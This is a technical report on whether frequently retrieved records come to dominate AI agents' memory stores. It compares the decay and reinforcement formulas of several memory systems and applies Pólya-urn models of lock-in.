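# Whether frequently retrieved memories come to dominate an AI agent's memory store

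## How agent memory works and why retrieval might strengthen a memory

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a description of the situation, chooses an action such as sending a message or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing again. Many agents also keep a memory store, a collection of written records outside the model that the agent can search in later sessions. A record may hold a fact, an event, a lesson or a stated aim. In some designs, each time the program retrieves a record, it becomes more likely to keep that record or retrieve it again. This report calls any rule with this effect retrieval reinforcement. Such a rule could in principle let a few early records supply most of what an agent reads about its own past. If one of them stated an aim, the aim might last because it was recorded early rather than because anyone still wanted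 it.

### Why agents keep records outside the model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model as a stateless function, meaning that it carries nothing over from one call to the next. On each call, the model has only the text in its context window, which has a fixed maximum length. An agent that works for several days produces more observations and tool outputs than the window can hold.

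A designer could paste as much history as possible into a very long context window. However, the computation needed to process the prompt grows with the square of its length (*Agent Memory*, 2026), and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that the model may fail to retrieve a passage even when it is in the window. Alternatively, the program could repeatedly condense the history into a summary. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives the example of a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which may remain after one round of summarising but be gone by the third. Du also cites MemoryArena, a benchmark whose later tasks depend on earlier sessions. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of its tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents with only a long context.

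### One cycle through a small store

Suppose an agent looks after a small museum's website, and after a month its store holds five records. A record's access count is the number of times the program has retrieved it.

| Record | Written | Text | Access count | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | day 1 | Aim: make the ticket page load in under two seconds | 9 | 0.71 |
| B | day 2 | The site's server is in Frankfurt | 1 | 0.38 |
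| C | day 5 | Compressing images cut the ticket page's load time from 4.1 to 2.8 seconds | 6 | 0.74 |
| D | day 12 | Updating the calendar plug-in broke the booking form | 2 | 0.45 |
| E | day 29 | On phones, the ticket page waits for the new payment script | 0 | 0.82 |

When the program writes a record, it also passes the text through an embedding model, which turns it into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. On day 30 a message arrives saying that visitors find the ticket page slow on their phones. The program embeds this message, which now serves as the query, and compares it with every record. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings *q* and *m*:

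cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It is the common measure of relevance, meaning how closely a record matches the current query. The program then places only the *k* highest-scoring records in the model's context. This is called top-*k* retrieval. With *k* = 2, those are records E and C. The model reads them along with the message and changes the page so that the payment script loads later. The program then saves a sixth record describing the fix, which the next query will search along with the other five. Saving a new record derived from retrieved ones is called write-back.

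Real stores are larger, and a smaller share of their records is retrieved. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) logged the memory of agents playing 25 games, with a median of 129 records per game. Each turn, the program placed about four records in context without the agent asking for them. Only 632 of the 3,262 records (19%) ever entered the context this way.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most agent memory frameworks use embedding search by default. It adds that retrieving a fixed number of records, *k*, lets in noise, because the program must return *k* records even when fewer are relevant. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. *The Retriever Should Remember* (Feng, Ding and Fan, 2026) observes that a record can share a query's topic without helping to answer it, while a record on an apparently distant subject can supply the missing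 date or cause. Designers therefore use other signals alongside similarity.

One signal is recency. A program can measure a record's age from when it was written, so that all records age at the same rate. Or it can set the age back to zero at each retrieval, a rule called a clock reset, so that a record retrieved every week is never more than a week old. A second signal is the access count. A third is a forgetting curve, a value that falls while the record goes unused, at a rate set by a stored number called the record's strength.

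The forgetting curve comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Around 1880, with himself as the only subject, he memorised rows of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. The saving shrank quickly at first and then slowly. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the procedure with one new subject and obtained similar results.

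### Ranking and retention

Reinforcement can affect both the order in which the program returns records (ranking) and whether it keeps them (retention).

*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) describes a system in which retrieval keeps a fact in the working tier longer without directly raising its rank. Each retrieval restores the fact's weight to its maximum and slows its later decay. An ordinary fact leaves the working tier after 46 turns of conversation if it is never retrieved, and after 206 if it is retrieved ten times. The default ranking does not use the weight, so ten retrievals do not by themselves lift a fact above a better match. A fact that leaves the working tier moves to an archive that the system still searches. Retrieval can still affect ranking indirectly, because the system merges ranked lists from both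 tiers, and a fact in the working tier can collect points from more lists than an archived one.

Deletion is harder to undo than a low rank, because a record that ranks third for one query may rank first for a differently worded one if it still exists. In the museum's store, a rule that discards unused records would first delete E, the record that identifies the fault. Hu and colleagues warn that rules that delete the least recently used records can remove knowledge that an agent rarely needs but cannot do without. Many systems therefore avoid outright deletion when storage is cheap.

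### Why designers reward retrieval

The case for some kind of selection is strong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes an evaluation in which reliability fell as irrelevant sessions accumulated around the relevant evidence, well before the store neared any capacity limit. According to *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), never forgetting dilutes search results, increases storage, and lets old memories crowd recent ones out of the context. Its remedy makes a memory's strength rise with its access count, which may still favor old memories because they have had the most time to be accessed.

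Some designers adopt strengthening and forgetting rules without testing them. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system that strengthens a memory each time it is retrieved and drops weak memories to keep search accurate and fast. The evaluation did not simulate the passage of time, so the forgetting rule had no effect on the scores.

The best argument for letting use decide which memories stay is that past use predicts future need. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, examined two years of *New York Times* headlines, speech addressed to children, and one author's incoming e-mail. They counted how often a word or sender had appeared in a window of 100 days or utterances, then checked whether it appeared in the next day or utterance. The relation was linear in all three sources. A word that had appeared in a proportion *P*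 of the previous 100 days' headlines had a probability of about *P* of appearing the next day; the figure was 0.76*P* for words spoken to children and 0.9*P* for e-mail senders. The probability also fell with the time since the last appearance. It is therefore sensible for a memory system to favour frequent and recent items. Feng and colleagues give a related reason to keep a history of retrieval. Some memories are relevant to several different needs, and a retriever that discards its relevance scores after each query has to identify those memories again every time.

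Past counts are weaker evidence of future need in an agent's memory store than in newspaper headlines. A reader's memory does not influence the next day's headlines, so the counts in that study measured demand from outside the reader's memory. An agent's access count measures how often the program returned a record. If the program already favours records with high counts, part of each count results from that rule, and the more weight the rule gives to counts, the less useful they are as a measure of need.

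### The loop

Frequently retrieved memories could come to dominate the store because each retrieval strengthens a record, which makes the program more likely to retrieve it again. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in its own design, where memories receive credit for contributing to an answer. Memories that the system already retrieves get more chances to receive credit, and may crowd out useful ones that it has seldom tried. To counter this, the design adds a bonus for records with few past retrievals.

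Suppose the museum's agent uses a crude rule that adds 0.02 to a record's score for each past retrieval. For the query of day 30, A scores 0.71 + 0.18 = 0.89, C scores 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86, and E stays at 0.82. The model therefore receives A and C, without the information about the payment script. The retrieval counts for A and C then rise by one. After eight such queries, C would score 1.02, and no unused record could displace it, even one that repeated the query word for word.

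That outcome depends on a bonus that grows without limit and ignores results. A rule that reacts to failure can behave differently. *When to Forget* (2026) simulated 10,000 episodes in which retrieval favoured memories with good track records. Frequently retrieved memories lost score whenever they led to failures, so the loop corrected itself. However, the simulated world never changed, and the result may not hold in one where useful memories go out of date.

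### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Frequently retrieved memories dominate" can mean that a few records account for most retrievals, that those records were stored early, or that they remain the most retrieved even though better records exist. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

The first is called concentration. In the museum's store, A and C account for 15 of 18 retrievals. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) measured concentration in multi-agent systems, where the most-used 10% of memories received between 21.1% and 62.0% of all insertions into context. They would have received 10% if all memories were used equally. Retrieval design can cause some of this concentration whatever the memories contain. *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) compared retrieval designs using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items get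 equal use and approaches 1 when a single item gets everything. On one type of graph, the coefficient rose from 0.350 with retrieval switched off to 0.633 with retrieval based on frequency. But concentration is not a fault in itself. Anderson and Schooler expected need to be highly skewed, with a few memories needed often and most almost never. If the museum's agent spent its first month on the ticket page, it may have needed A and C as often as it retrieved them.

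The claim that early memories have an advantage needs separate evidence, because the dominant records could just as well be recent. The comparison must also account for how long each memory has been stored. A has been available for retrieval for 29 days and E for one, so A's total would probably be higher even under a rule that ignored past use. *Remembering Is Not Enough* rightly reports the age of memories at insertion separately from the concentration of their use.

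Lock-in is concentration that persists after better-matching records have become available. This is the damaging case, and the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing which records were better, and an agent's log usually doesn't show that. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, studied logs that list which memories an agent retrieved in each episode and whether it then succeeded. If the agent retrieves exactly *k* memories in every episode, the log cannot determine the value of any of them, however long it grows. In the simplest case, where the memories' contributions add up, one can raise every memory's value by *s*, lower the agent's baseline success without memories by *ks*, and predict the same result in every episode. Across 55 configurations of fourteen standard benchmarks, Behnam found no memory whose value the log determined.

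A sufficiently varied log can still be used to determine the differences between memories, which is all a comparison needs. The museum's log is not varied enough. Its 18 retrievals came from nine queries that each retrieved two memories, so A was retrieved every time. The log therefore has no episode without A for comparison, and none with E. A's high count measures how often the program selected it, not whether E would have been more useful.

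### Why an aim is a special case

Record B can help the agent answer a question about servers, while Record A can change what the agent works on for hours. After reading A, the agent may compress more images, save a note about the compression, and later search its store for other ways to speed up the page, a search that closely matches A. Du describes this pattern as a feedback loop in which an agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory, and what it writes shapes its later decisions. Du also lists the agent's current subgoal among the signals that a program can use to build a query, so a stored aim that supplies the subgoal also helps shape the query that retrieves it. Similarity alone can produce this loop without retrieval reinforcement, so researchers who found an old aim persisting would still have to determine which of the two mechanisms was responsible.

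Some evidence links what an agent retrieves to what it does. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent's error rate rose from 0.32 when all the memories it retrieved were sound to 0.61 when all were wrong, and the association held among tasks of similar difficulty. However, that finding concerns faulty memories, not aims. The nearest parallel is what Du calls self-reinforcing error, in which an agent that wrongly concludes that a service always fails stops calling it, and so never gathers the evidence that would correct the record. An agent that keeps working on page speed might likewise write few records about anything else the museum needs. This is conjecture for now, since nobody appears to have tracked an early aim in a store that strengthens memories when they are retrieved.

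It also applies only to some aims. In Du's formal description of an agent, active goals are an input separate from the retrieved memories, and the model receives them on every step whatever the store returns. An operator's permanent instruction in the prompt works this way. Record A reaches the model only when the program retrieves it, so the retrieval rule affects whether it survives.

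## How existing systems reward retrieval

Whether an early record keeps reaching the model depends on what the program does after each retrieval. Existing systems use three kinds of rules, and many combine two of them. A clock reset stores only the time of the latest retrieval, so one retrieval yesterday counts as much as fifty. A growing count raises a record's score with its total number of retrievals. Slowed forgetting makes a record's score decay more slowly after each retrieval.

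### Two designs from 2023

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village whose characters each run on a language model. A character's program stores everything the character perceives, and each record has two timestamps, one for its creation and one for its latest retrieval. The recency of a record is

recency = 0.995^*h*

where *h* is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved it. An idle record loses half its recency in ln 2 / −ln 0.995 ≈ 138 hours, a little under six days, and a single retrieval restores all of it. The program adds recency to relevance and to an importance rating, then puts the highest-scoring records in the prompt. This is a clock reset that affects ranking only.

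The half-life poorly predicts how much a retrieval raises a record's total score, because the program rescales each of the three component scores before adding them, so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a store holds three records, last retrieved 0, 10 and 20 hours ago. Their raw recency scores are 1, 0.951 and 0.905, but after rescaling they are 1, 0.49 and 0. Twenty idle hours now lower a record's score by a full point, the same as the gap between the most and least relevant records in the store. When idle times in a store range from zero to several months, rescaling barely changes the recency scores.

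MemoryBank, a memory system for AI companions from the same year, uses a forgetting curve instead:

*R* = e^(−*t*/*S*)

Here *R* is retention, *t* is the time since the last recall and *S* is the record's strength. Each recall resets *t* to zero and raises *S*, so the record fades more slowly afterwards. If *S* starts at one day and each recall adds one more, a record that has never been recalled has a retention of 0.05 after three days, while a record with four recalls has a retention of 0.55 three days after the last of them. MemoryBank uses *R* to decide which records to forget.

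### Resetting the clock

LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, offers the clock reset as a ready-made component. LangChain's *Time-Weighted Retriever* scores each record as

score = (1 − decay rate)^*hours* + similarity

where *hours* counts from the last access. With a decay rate of 0.005 the curve is the same as in *Generative Agents*, but LangChain adds it without rescaling. In the example above, 20 idle hours would cost a record 0.095 instead of a full point. Two systems can therefore share a decay curve and give retrieval very different amounts of influence.

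*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a similar rule, in which the designer can set the weighting between similarity and recency. It compares the reset to least-recently-used caching, in which a computer discards whatever has gone unused the longest. One reason it gives for decay is that a user's preference from six months ago may be out of date. The reset works against this, because the program treats a preference the agent retrieved yesterday as one day old, even if the user has since changed their mind. The guide lists it as a feature that frequently accessed memories stay fresh regardless of when they were created.

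A clock reset can also control retention. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a set of safeguards for agent memory called SSGM, and adopt a decay rule that they credit to Huang and colleagues (2025):

*w* = exp(−(*Δτ*/*η*)^*κ*)

*Δτ* is the time since the last successful retrieval, *η* sets the time scale, and *κ* sets the shape of the curve, which is a Weibull curve. When *κ* is 1, the decay is exponential. With *η* at 30 days and *κ* at 2, a record that isn't retrieved keeps a weight of 0.78 after 15 days but only 0.02 after 60. With *κ* at 0.5, the weight falls faster at first and then more slowly, reaching 0.49 after 15 days and 0.24 after 60. The program would delete or archive a record once its weight fell below a threshold. SSGM is a conceptual framework, so there are no test results to support these choices.

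A designer can soften the reset by having retrieval restore only part of the recency score. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) describes a conversational agent, modelled on a particular person, that computes recency as a weighted sum of two decaying terms. One depends on the time since the memory was created and the other on the time since it was last accessed. If the weights are equal, retrieving a very old memory restores its recency to half that of a new memory.

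### Counting past retrievals

Under a clock reset, a record's hundredth retrieval does no more for it than its first. The best-known formula in which each retrieval adds something comes from ACT-R, a theory of human cognition developed by John Anderson. It gives each memory a base-level activation:

*B* = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*) + *t*₂^(−*d*) + … + *t*ₙ^(−*d*))

Each *t* is the time since one past use, and *d* is usually 0.5. Each use adds a term that shrinks over time, so activation rises with frequency and falls with disuse, as does the need for a word or a sender in Anderson and Schooler's data. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* describes Memory Bear as an agent memory system that combines ACT-R with a forgetting curve.

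Suppose an agent used record P once a day from 29 to 20 days ago and has not used it since. It used record Q only once, yesterday. P's ten terms add up to 2.03 and Q's single term is 1, so ACT-R ranks P higher. A clock reset would rank Q higher, because the agent used it more recently.

The result depends on how quickly old uses lose their value. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, describe a memory system that also sums over past accesses, but with exponential terms:

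*f* = e^(−*κ*(*t* − *t*₁)) + e^(−*κ*(*t* − *t*₂)) + …

Here *t* is the present and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times of past accesses. If *κ* were 0.2 per day, P would score 0.09 and Q 0.82, which reverses the ACT-R ranking. FadeMem converts the sum to *f*/(1 + *f*), which can never exceed 1, so the twentieth access in a day adds much less than the first. A memory's importance score combines this converted value with the memory's relevance to the recent context and the time since its creation.

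Other designs keep a plain access count and take its logarithm. docs.rs, the documentation site for libraries in the programming language Rust, describes a function that computes

weight = 0.5^(*age*/*half-life*) + 0.05 × log₂(1 + *count*)

with a maximum of 1. Age runs from the last access, and the half-life is one week. The part that comes from the count never decays. A record with 1,023 accesses keeps a weight of at least 0.5 however long it lies idle. A record with no accesses has that weight when its age is one week, and then falls further. However, the maximum protects new records to some extent, because any record whose age is zero has a weight of 1 whatever its count. The program combines this weight with text matching and other signals to rank results.

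A memory plugin on the site of LM Studio, a program for running language models on one's own computer, divides the logarithm of each count by that of the highest:

frequency = log(1 + *count*) / log(1 + *highest count*)

The logarithmic scaling is meant to stop a single heavily accessed memory from dominating, according to a comment in the code, but it only partly does so. It raises the scores of records in the middle. If the highest count is 99, a record with nine accesses scores 0.5, where simple division would have given it 0.09. But the most-used record still scores 1, and a record that has never been retrieved, such as a new one, still scores 0.

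Nowledge's *Memory decay* describes scoring memories by how recently they were used and the logarithm of how often they were used, with more weight on recency. A memory that the user relied on last year but has not used since will fade, though more slowly than one that was rarely used.

Mem0, a company that sells a memory service for agents, released a feature called Memory Decay on 4 May 2026 (Mem0, 2026). It applies only to projects whose owners turn it on. According to Mem0's *Memory Decay*, each time a search returns a memory, the program adds the time to that memory's access history and keeps the latest 20 entries. At the next search, it multiplies the memory's relevance score by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5, calculated from this history. This changes how memories are ranked but doesn't delete any. The factor is about 1.5 for a memory just stored or retrieved, between 0.6 and 1.0 after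 a few idle days, and about 0.3 after many months. The company publishes these ranges but not the formula.

The factor can rank a just-retrieved memory above a much more relevant one that has long been idle. A just-retrieved memory with a relevance of 0.30 scores 0.45, while a long-idle memory with a relevance of 0.90 scores 0.27. The idle memory ranks higher only if it is more than five times as relevant. This contradicts the documentation, which states that the factor can reorder results without ever dominating relevance, and Mem0's announcement of the feature, which states that strong matches still win even when they are old. The program limits the effect by reordering only a pool of the best matches, three times as many as the user requested and at least 50. In a store with fewer than 50 memories, though, every memory that passes the relevance threshold is in the pool.

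Mem0's *Agent Memory Staleness* reports a small test in which a frequently retrieved memory displaced a more relevant one. The tester stored eight memories, including a penicillin allergy and a piece of trivia about the discovery of penicillin. With the feature that uses access history in ranking turned off, the allergy ranked first for a query about it. The tester then ran 12 rounds of searches to build up an access history for the trivia, and with the feature on, the trivia ranked first and the allergy dropped out of the top five. The article argues that repeated retrieval is a better sign of usefulness than age, because a memory that the system keeps selecting must be useful, but its own test is a counterexample. Mem0 advises leaving the feature off for facts that stay true until someone revokes them, such as allergies and legal commitments. A long-term aim seems to belong on that list.

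### Slowing the forgetting

Designs that slow forgetting differ most in how quickly the benefit grows with repeated retrieval. *SuperLocalMemory* is at the cautious end. It uses the same curve as MemoryBank, e^(−*t*/*S*), with

*S* = *α* log(1 + *count*) + terms for importance, confirmations and emotional salience

and a minimum value for *S*. In the published configuration *α* is 2, and the reported half-lives imply that *S* is in hours. If the logarithm is natural, going from 10 retrievals to 20 adds about 1.3 hours to *S*.

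The system classes a memory as forgotten once retention falls to 0.05, which takes about three times *S* in hours. In a simulation of 30 days, facts that the agent accessed daily reached an *S* of 11.28 and would cross the threshold about 34 hours after their last access. Facts that the agent accessed every three days had an *S* of 6.67 and would cross it after 20 hours, long before the next access. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* reports these facts as stored in compressed form rather than deleted, because they were measured 12 hours after an access. The daily facts also had higher importance ratings and more confirmations than the rest, so their greater strength does not come from retrieval alone.

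The same system could also affect ranking. It is designed to store a memory's embedding with fewer bits as the memory fades, and to use a distance measure that ranks compressed memories lower. The current release keeps all embeddings at full precision by default, which turns this effect off.

At the other extreme is NMAFC, the two-tier system of Edogun and colleagues. A fact's weight starts at 1 and falls as

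*w* = e^(−*λΔt*), with *λ* = *λ*₀ e^(−0.15*k*)

where *Δt* is the number of conversation turns since the last retrieval and *k* is the access count. For an ordinary fact, *λ*₀ is 0.05. The fact leaves the working tier when *w* drops below 0.1, which happens after ln 10 / *λ* turns. With no retrievals this is 2.303 / 0.05 = 46 turns. Ten retrievals multiply *λ* by e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22, which gives 2.303 / 0.0112 = 206 turns, counted from the last retrieval.

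Each further retrieval extends this period by 16%, and the rule has no ceiling:

| Past retrievals | Turns in the working tier after the last one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46 |
| 5 | 97 |
| 10 | 206 |
| 20 | 925 |
| 30 | 4,145 |

The period depends on the number of retrievals but not on their timing. A fact returned by ten consecutive queries gets the same 206 turns as one the agent needed ten times over several months. An early burst of activity could therefore have a lasting effect on what stays in the working tier. The damage would be limited, since the archive stays searchable and the default ranking ignores the weight. The ranking ignores it because using it made answers harder to find.

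*SuperLocalMemory* describes its own logarithm as producing the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they spread their study over time. But its formula also contains only a count, so it can't distinguish ten retrievals in an hour from ten in a month. FadeMem does take timing into account. Each access changes a memory's strength *v* to

*v* + *Δv* (1 − *v*) e^(−*n*/*N*)

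where *n* is the number of accesses within a recent window and *N* controls how fast the benefit shrinks. Suppose *Δv* is 0.5, *N* is 5 and the memory's strength is 0.4. An access after a long gap raises the strength to 0.7, while an access that follows ten others in the window raises it only to 0.44.

FadeMem also slows the decay of memories with high importance scores, which depend partly on access history. A memory moves to a long-term layer when its importance reaches 0.7 and to a short-term layer when its importance falls below 0.3. Ignoring the further effect of importance on the decay rate, the half-life is 11.25 days in the long-term layer and 5.02 days in the short-term layer. FadeMem deletes memories whose strength falls too low or that have gone unused for too long.

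FadeMem calculates a memory's decay from the date it was created, so retrieval doesn't make an old memory count as new. When new information contradicts a stored memory, FadeMem also weakens the stored one, and weakens it more the older it is. A frequently retrieved but outdated memory could lose strength this way, provided the language model recognises the contradiction.

Several smaller projects slow forgetting gently. In OpenMemory's *Decay Algorithm*, each reinforcement closes 15% of the gap between a memory's current strength and 1. A separate multiplier, 1 + 0.3 log(1 + *count*), slows the decay and rises from 1.72 after ten accesses to about 2.2 after fifty. Over the same range, NMAFC's formula multiplies a memory's time in the working tier by about 400.

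Cognitive Memory's *Decay Model* describes a similar multiplier with a coefficient of 0.1 and a maximum of 2, which a memory would reach only after about 22,000 accesses. The TypeScript version extends the basic formula with this multiplier, so two agents that use the same product can follow different rules.

*CAMeR* (2026) describes an exploratory version in which a neural network with 81 parameters sets each memory's decay factor from its current weight, its access frequency and the time since its last access. The factor ranges from 0.80 to 0.99 per step, giving half-lives of 3 to 69 steps. The network learns from examples how access frequency affects decay, so the formula does not guarantee that frequent access slows forgetting. With the available training data, the network did not outperform a fixed factor of 0.99.

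### The rules side by side

| System | Family | What repeated retrieval adds | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Agents* | Clock reset | Nothing beyond the latest retrieval | Ranking |
| LangChain | Clock reset | Nothing beyond the latest retrieval | Ranking |
| SSGM (Lam and colleagues) | Clock reset | Nothing beyond the latest retrieval | Retention; can also lower rank |
| MemoryBank | Clock reset and slowed forgetting | Strength rises with each recall | Retention |
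| ACT-R | Growing count | Each use adds a slowly fading term | Ranking |
| Rust function on docs.rs | Clock reset and growing count | A logarithmic bonus that never fades | Ranking |
| Mem0 | Clock reset and growing count | History of up to 20 accesses; factor of at most 1.5 | Ranking |
| FadeMem (Wei and colleagues) | Growing count and slowed forgetting | Shrinking gains in strength and importance | Retention |
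| *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* | Clock reset and slowed forgetting | Strength grows with the logarithm of the count | Retention; ranking only if embeddings are compressed |
| NMAFC (Edogun and colleagues) | Clock reset and slowed forgetting | Time in the working tier grows exponentially | Retention in the working tier |

### What programs count as a retrieval

All these formulas depend on what the program counts as a retrieval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* refreshes a memory when the agent has retrieved and used it, and Lam and colleagues count only successful retrievals. Both conditions would require a way to tell whether a record helped. Mem0 and NMAFC don't need one because they reward every record that a search returns. NMAFC places up to 20 facts in the prompt for each question, so a fact that regularly ranks twentieth gains as much as the one that supplies the answer.

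Testing an agent's memory can change it. Edogun and colleagues point out that asking their 1,985 benchmark questions would have altered the access counts, which would then have reflected the benchmark rather than real use. They therefore ran the evaluation on a read-only store. This made the comparison reproducible, but it also means their main accuracy results don't show how the system behaves as reinforcement accumulates over those questions.

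*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) found a more serious problem in a coding agent. The program updated an item's access count and last-access time whenever it included the item in the prompt, even if only as a short pointer to its content. At the next step, the rule for deciding what to keep therefore relied on which items the program had recently included, not which ones the agent had needed. One of the researchers' later selection rules used a separate record of actual demand, while another still used the old counters. They drew no conclusion about whether true recency or reuse is a helpful signal.

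### Systems that do not reward retrieval

It is hard to tell how common retrieval reinforcement is. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use the scoring scheme of *Generative Agents*, but a system can use that scheme without resetting a record's age at each retrieval. Mesa-LLM, a library for simulating groups of agents, is one example. Its *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* credits *Generative Agents* and uses the same decay factor of 0.995, but it measures a record's age from when the program wrote it, so retrieval has no effect. By default, it also keeps at most 200 records and drops the oldest to make room, however often the agent has used them, so an early record cannot last unless the agent writes it again.

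*EvolveMem* (2026) also bases recency on a memory's age. A language model can adjust the recency half-life, among other settings, as the system tunes itself. If no half-life is set, recency does not affect ranking.

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* compares commercial products and lists Mem0, Letta, Zep and LangMem as lacking a mathematical forgetting rule. The comparison comes from a competitor and is out of date for Mem0. It also doesn't establish whether the other three reset clocks or count accesses in some other way. Mem0's documentation is a better source on its own default, which is that search results are unaffected until a customer turns on Memory Decay. If the customer later turns the feature off, the access history remains, so a project can hold a log of past retrievals that doesn't affect its rankings.

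Many coding agents keep their notes in plain text files such as CLAUDE.md, which *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* counts among the descendants of agent-managed memory. If the program loads the whole file at the start of a session, there are no individual retrievals to reward. A goal written in the file early on would reach the model every session until someone edited it out.

Some stores also protect particular records by means other than retrieval. In *Generative Agents*, the language model rates each record's importance once, at creation, and the rating never decays, so an aim with a high rating keeps that advantage whether or not the program retrieves it. NMAFC sets the decay rate to zero for facts about who the user is, so an aim that the program filed as one of these facts would never leave the working tier. In the TypeScript version of Cognitive Memory, the highest importance rating triples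 the time constant of forgetting, while ten accesses lengthen it by only 24%. If an early aim outlasted its neighbours in that system, its importance rating would be a more likely cause than its retrievals.

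## Mathematical models of when early records keep their lead

The formulas in existing systems give the effect of a single retrieval, but an early record keeps or loses its lead over thousands of retrievals, each of which changes the odds of the next. Mathematicians have studied such processes since the 1920s, mostly as games with balls and urns. Their theorems are about balls and network links, not agents, and the calculations below that apply them to memory stores use illustrative numbers, not measurements of any system.

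### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls approaches a limit, but that limit is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). One urn may settle near 20% red and another near 70%, although both started the same way.

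The final red share depends mostly on the early draws. The first draw moves the share from a half to either a third or two thirds, while the thousandth can move it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If the colours were two equally relevant records and the draws were retrievals, a record retrieved often by chance in its first week could keep a large share permanently. Pemantle notes that economists call this "lock-in". This report uses that term more narrowly and classes this case only as concentration, because neither colour is better than the other.

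A more general urn model adds a ball of each colour with probability proportional to *count*^*g*, where *count* is the number of balls of that colour already in the urn. Setting *g* to 1 gives Pólya's urn. When *g* is below 1, the colours' shares even out over time, and when *g* is above 1, every ball added after some point is the same colour.

A proof that Pemantle credits to Herman Rubin explains why the change comes at *g* = 1. It gives each colour an alarm clock that rings at random moments and adds a ball of that colour at each ring. While the colour has *j* balls, the average wait for the next ring is 1/*j*^*g*. A clock that runs twice as fast is twice as likely to ring first, so the order of the rings follows the same probabilities as draws from the urn. With *g* = 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so each clock rings infinitely often in a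 finite time. The colour whose clock does this first has received infinitely many balls while its rival still has a finite number. With *g* = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so neither clock rings infinitely often in a finite time.

The same test works for other rules. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) proves that when an item's chance of selection is proportional to a function *F*(*count*), one item eventually receives all further selections if and only if the sum of 1/*F*(*j*) over all *j* is finite.

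The boundary at *g* = 1 is less sharp over an agent's lifetime than in the theorem. Oliveira, in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, studied how long two competitors take to separate when *g* is above 1. The probability that neither has a clear lead after *n* balls shrinks in proportion to *n*^(1−*g*). Multiplying the number of balls by ten therefore cuts this probability by 90% when *g* = 2, but by only about 20% when *g* = 1.1. Once a leader emerges, it usually stays ahead. For example, a competitor with 52% of a large number of balls will very probably never fall back to 51%.

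A competitor can lead permanently without dominating. According to *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, one of two competitors eventually takes a permanent lead whenever *g* is above 1/2, but both shares still approach 50% if *g* is below 1. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) cautions that real monopolies are usually weaker than the model's and often have more than one very large holder.

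### From a retrieval score to an urn

Several existing systems reward a record with the logarithm of its access count. Suppose a program computes

score = relevance + *w* ln(1 + *count*)

and retrieves one record at a time, with probability proportional to e^(score/*T*). The number *T* sets how much chance enters the selection. When *T* is small, the highest score nearly always wins, and when *T* is large, the choice is close to random. Substituting the score gives

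e^(score/*T*) = e^(relevance/*T*) × (1 + *count*)^(*w*/*T*)

The second factor is the power-law urn, with 1 + *count* as the number of balls and

*g* = *w*/*T*

The first factor is a fixed multiplier that favours more relevant records. Whether past retrievals lead one record to dominate therefore depends on how large the bonus is relative to the amount of randomness.

Some designs deliberately add randomness. Danig (2026), in *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems*, proposes an untested design whose score for each memory includes relevance, log(*count* + 1), a penalty for the time since the last use, and random noise. The noise comes from ACT-R, where it makes the probability of recalling a memory rise smoothly with its activation instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold (*Exploration in Free Word Association Networks*, 2013).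 The logarithm has a weight of 1 in Danig's formula, so if the noise acts like *T*, *g* is above 1 whenever *T* is below 1. Danig warns that updating a memory on retrieval alone creates a "popularity loop", so the design counts only uses that later evidence supports, such as a confirmation or a successful action.

Most programs retrieve the records with the highest scores, without adding noise. For them, *T* represents how much relevance varies from one query to the next. This variation sometimes gives a record a higher score than one that usually ranks above it.

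The table shows how a newer, more relevant record fares against an older one as *w* increases, with *T* = 0.1. The older record has a relevance of 0.60 and 20 past retrievals. The newer one has a relevance of 0.70 and no past retrievals. The fourth column is based on average growth rates and does not account for chance.

| *w* | *g* | Chance that the better record gets the next retrieval | Retrievals until the two counts are equal | Better record's long-run share |
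|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73% | 43 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 37% | 67 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 11% | 225 | approaches 100% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.6% | never | almost certainly 0% |

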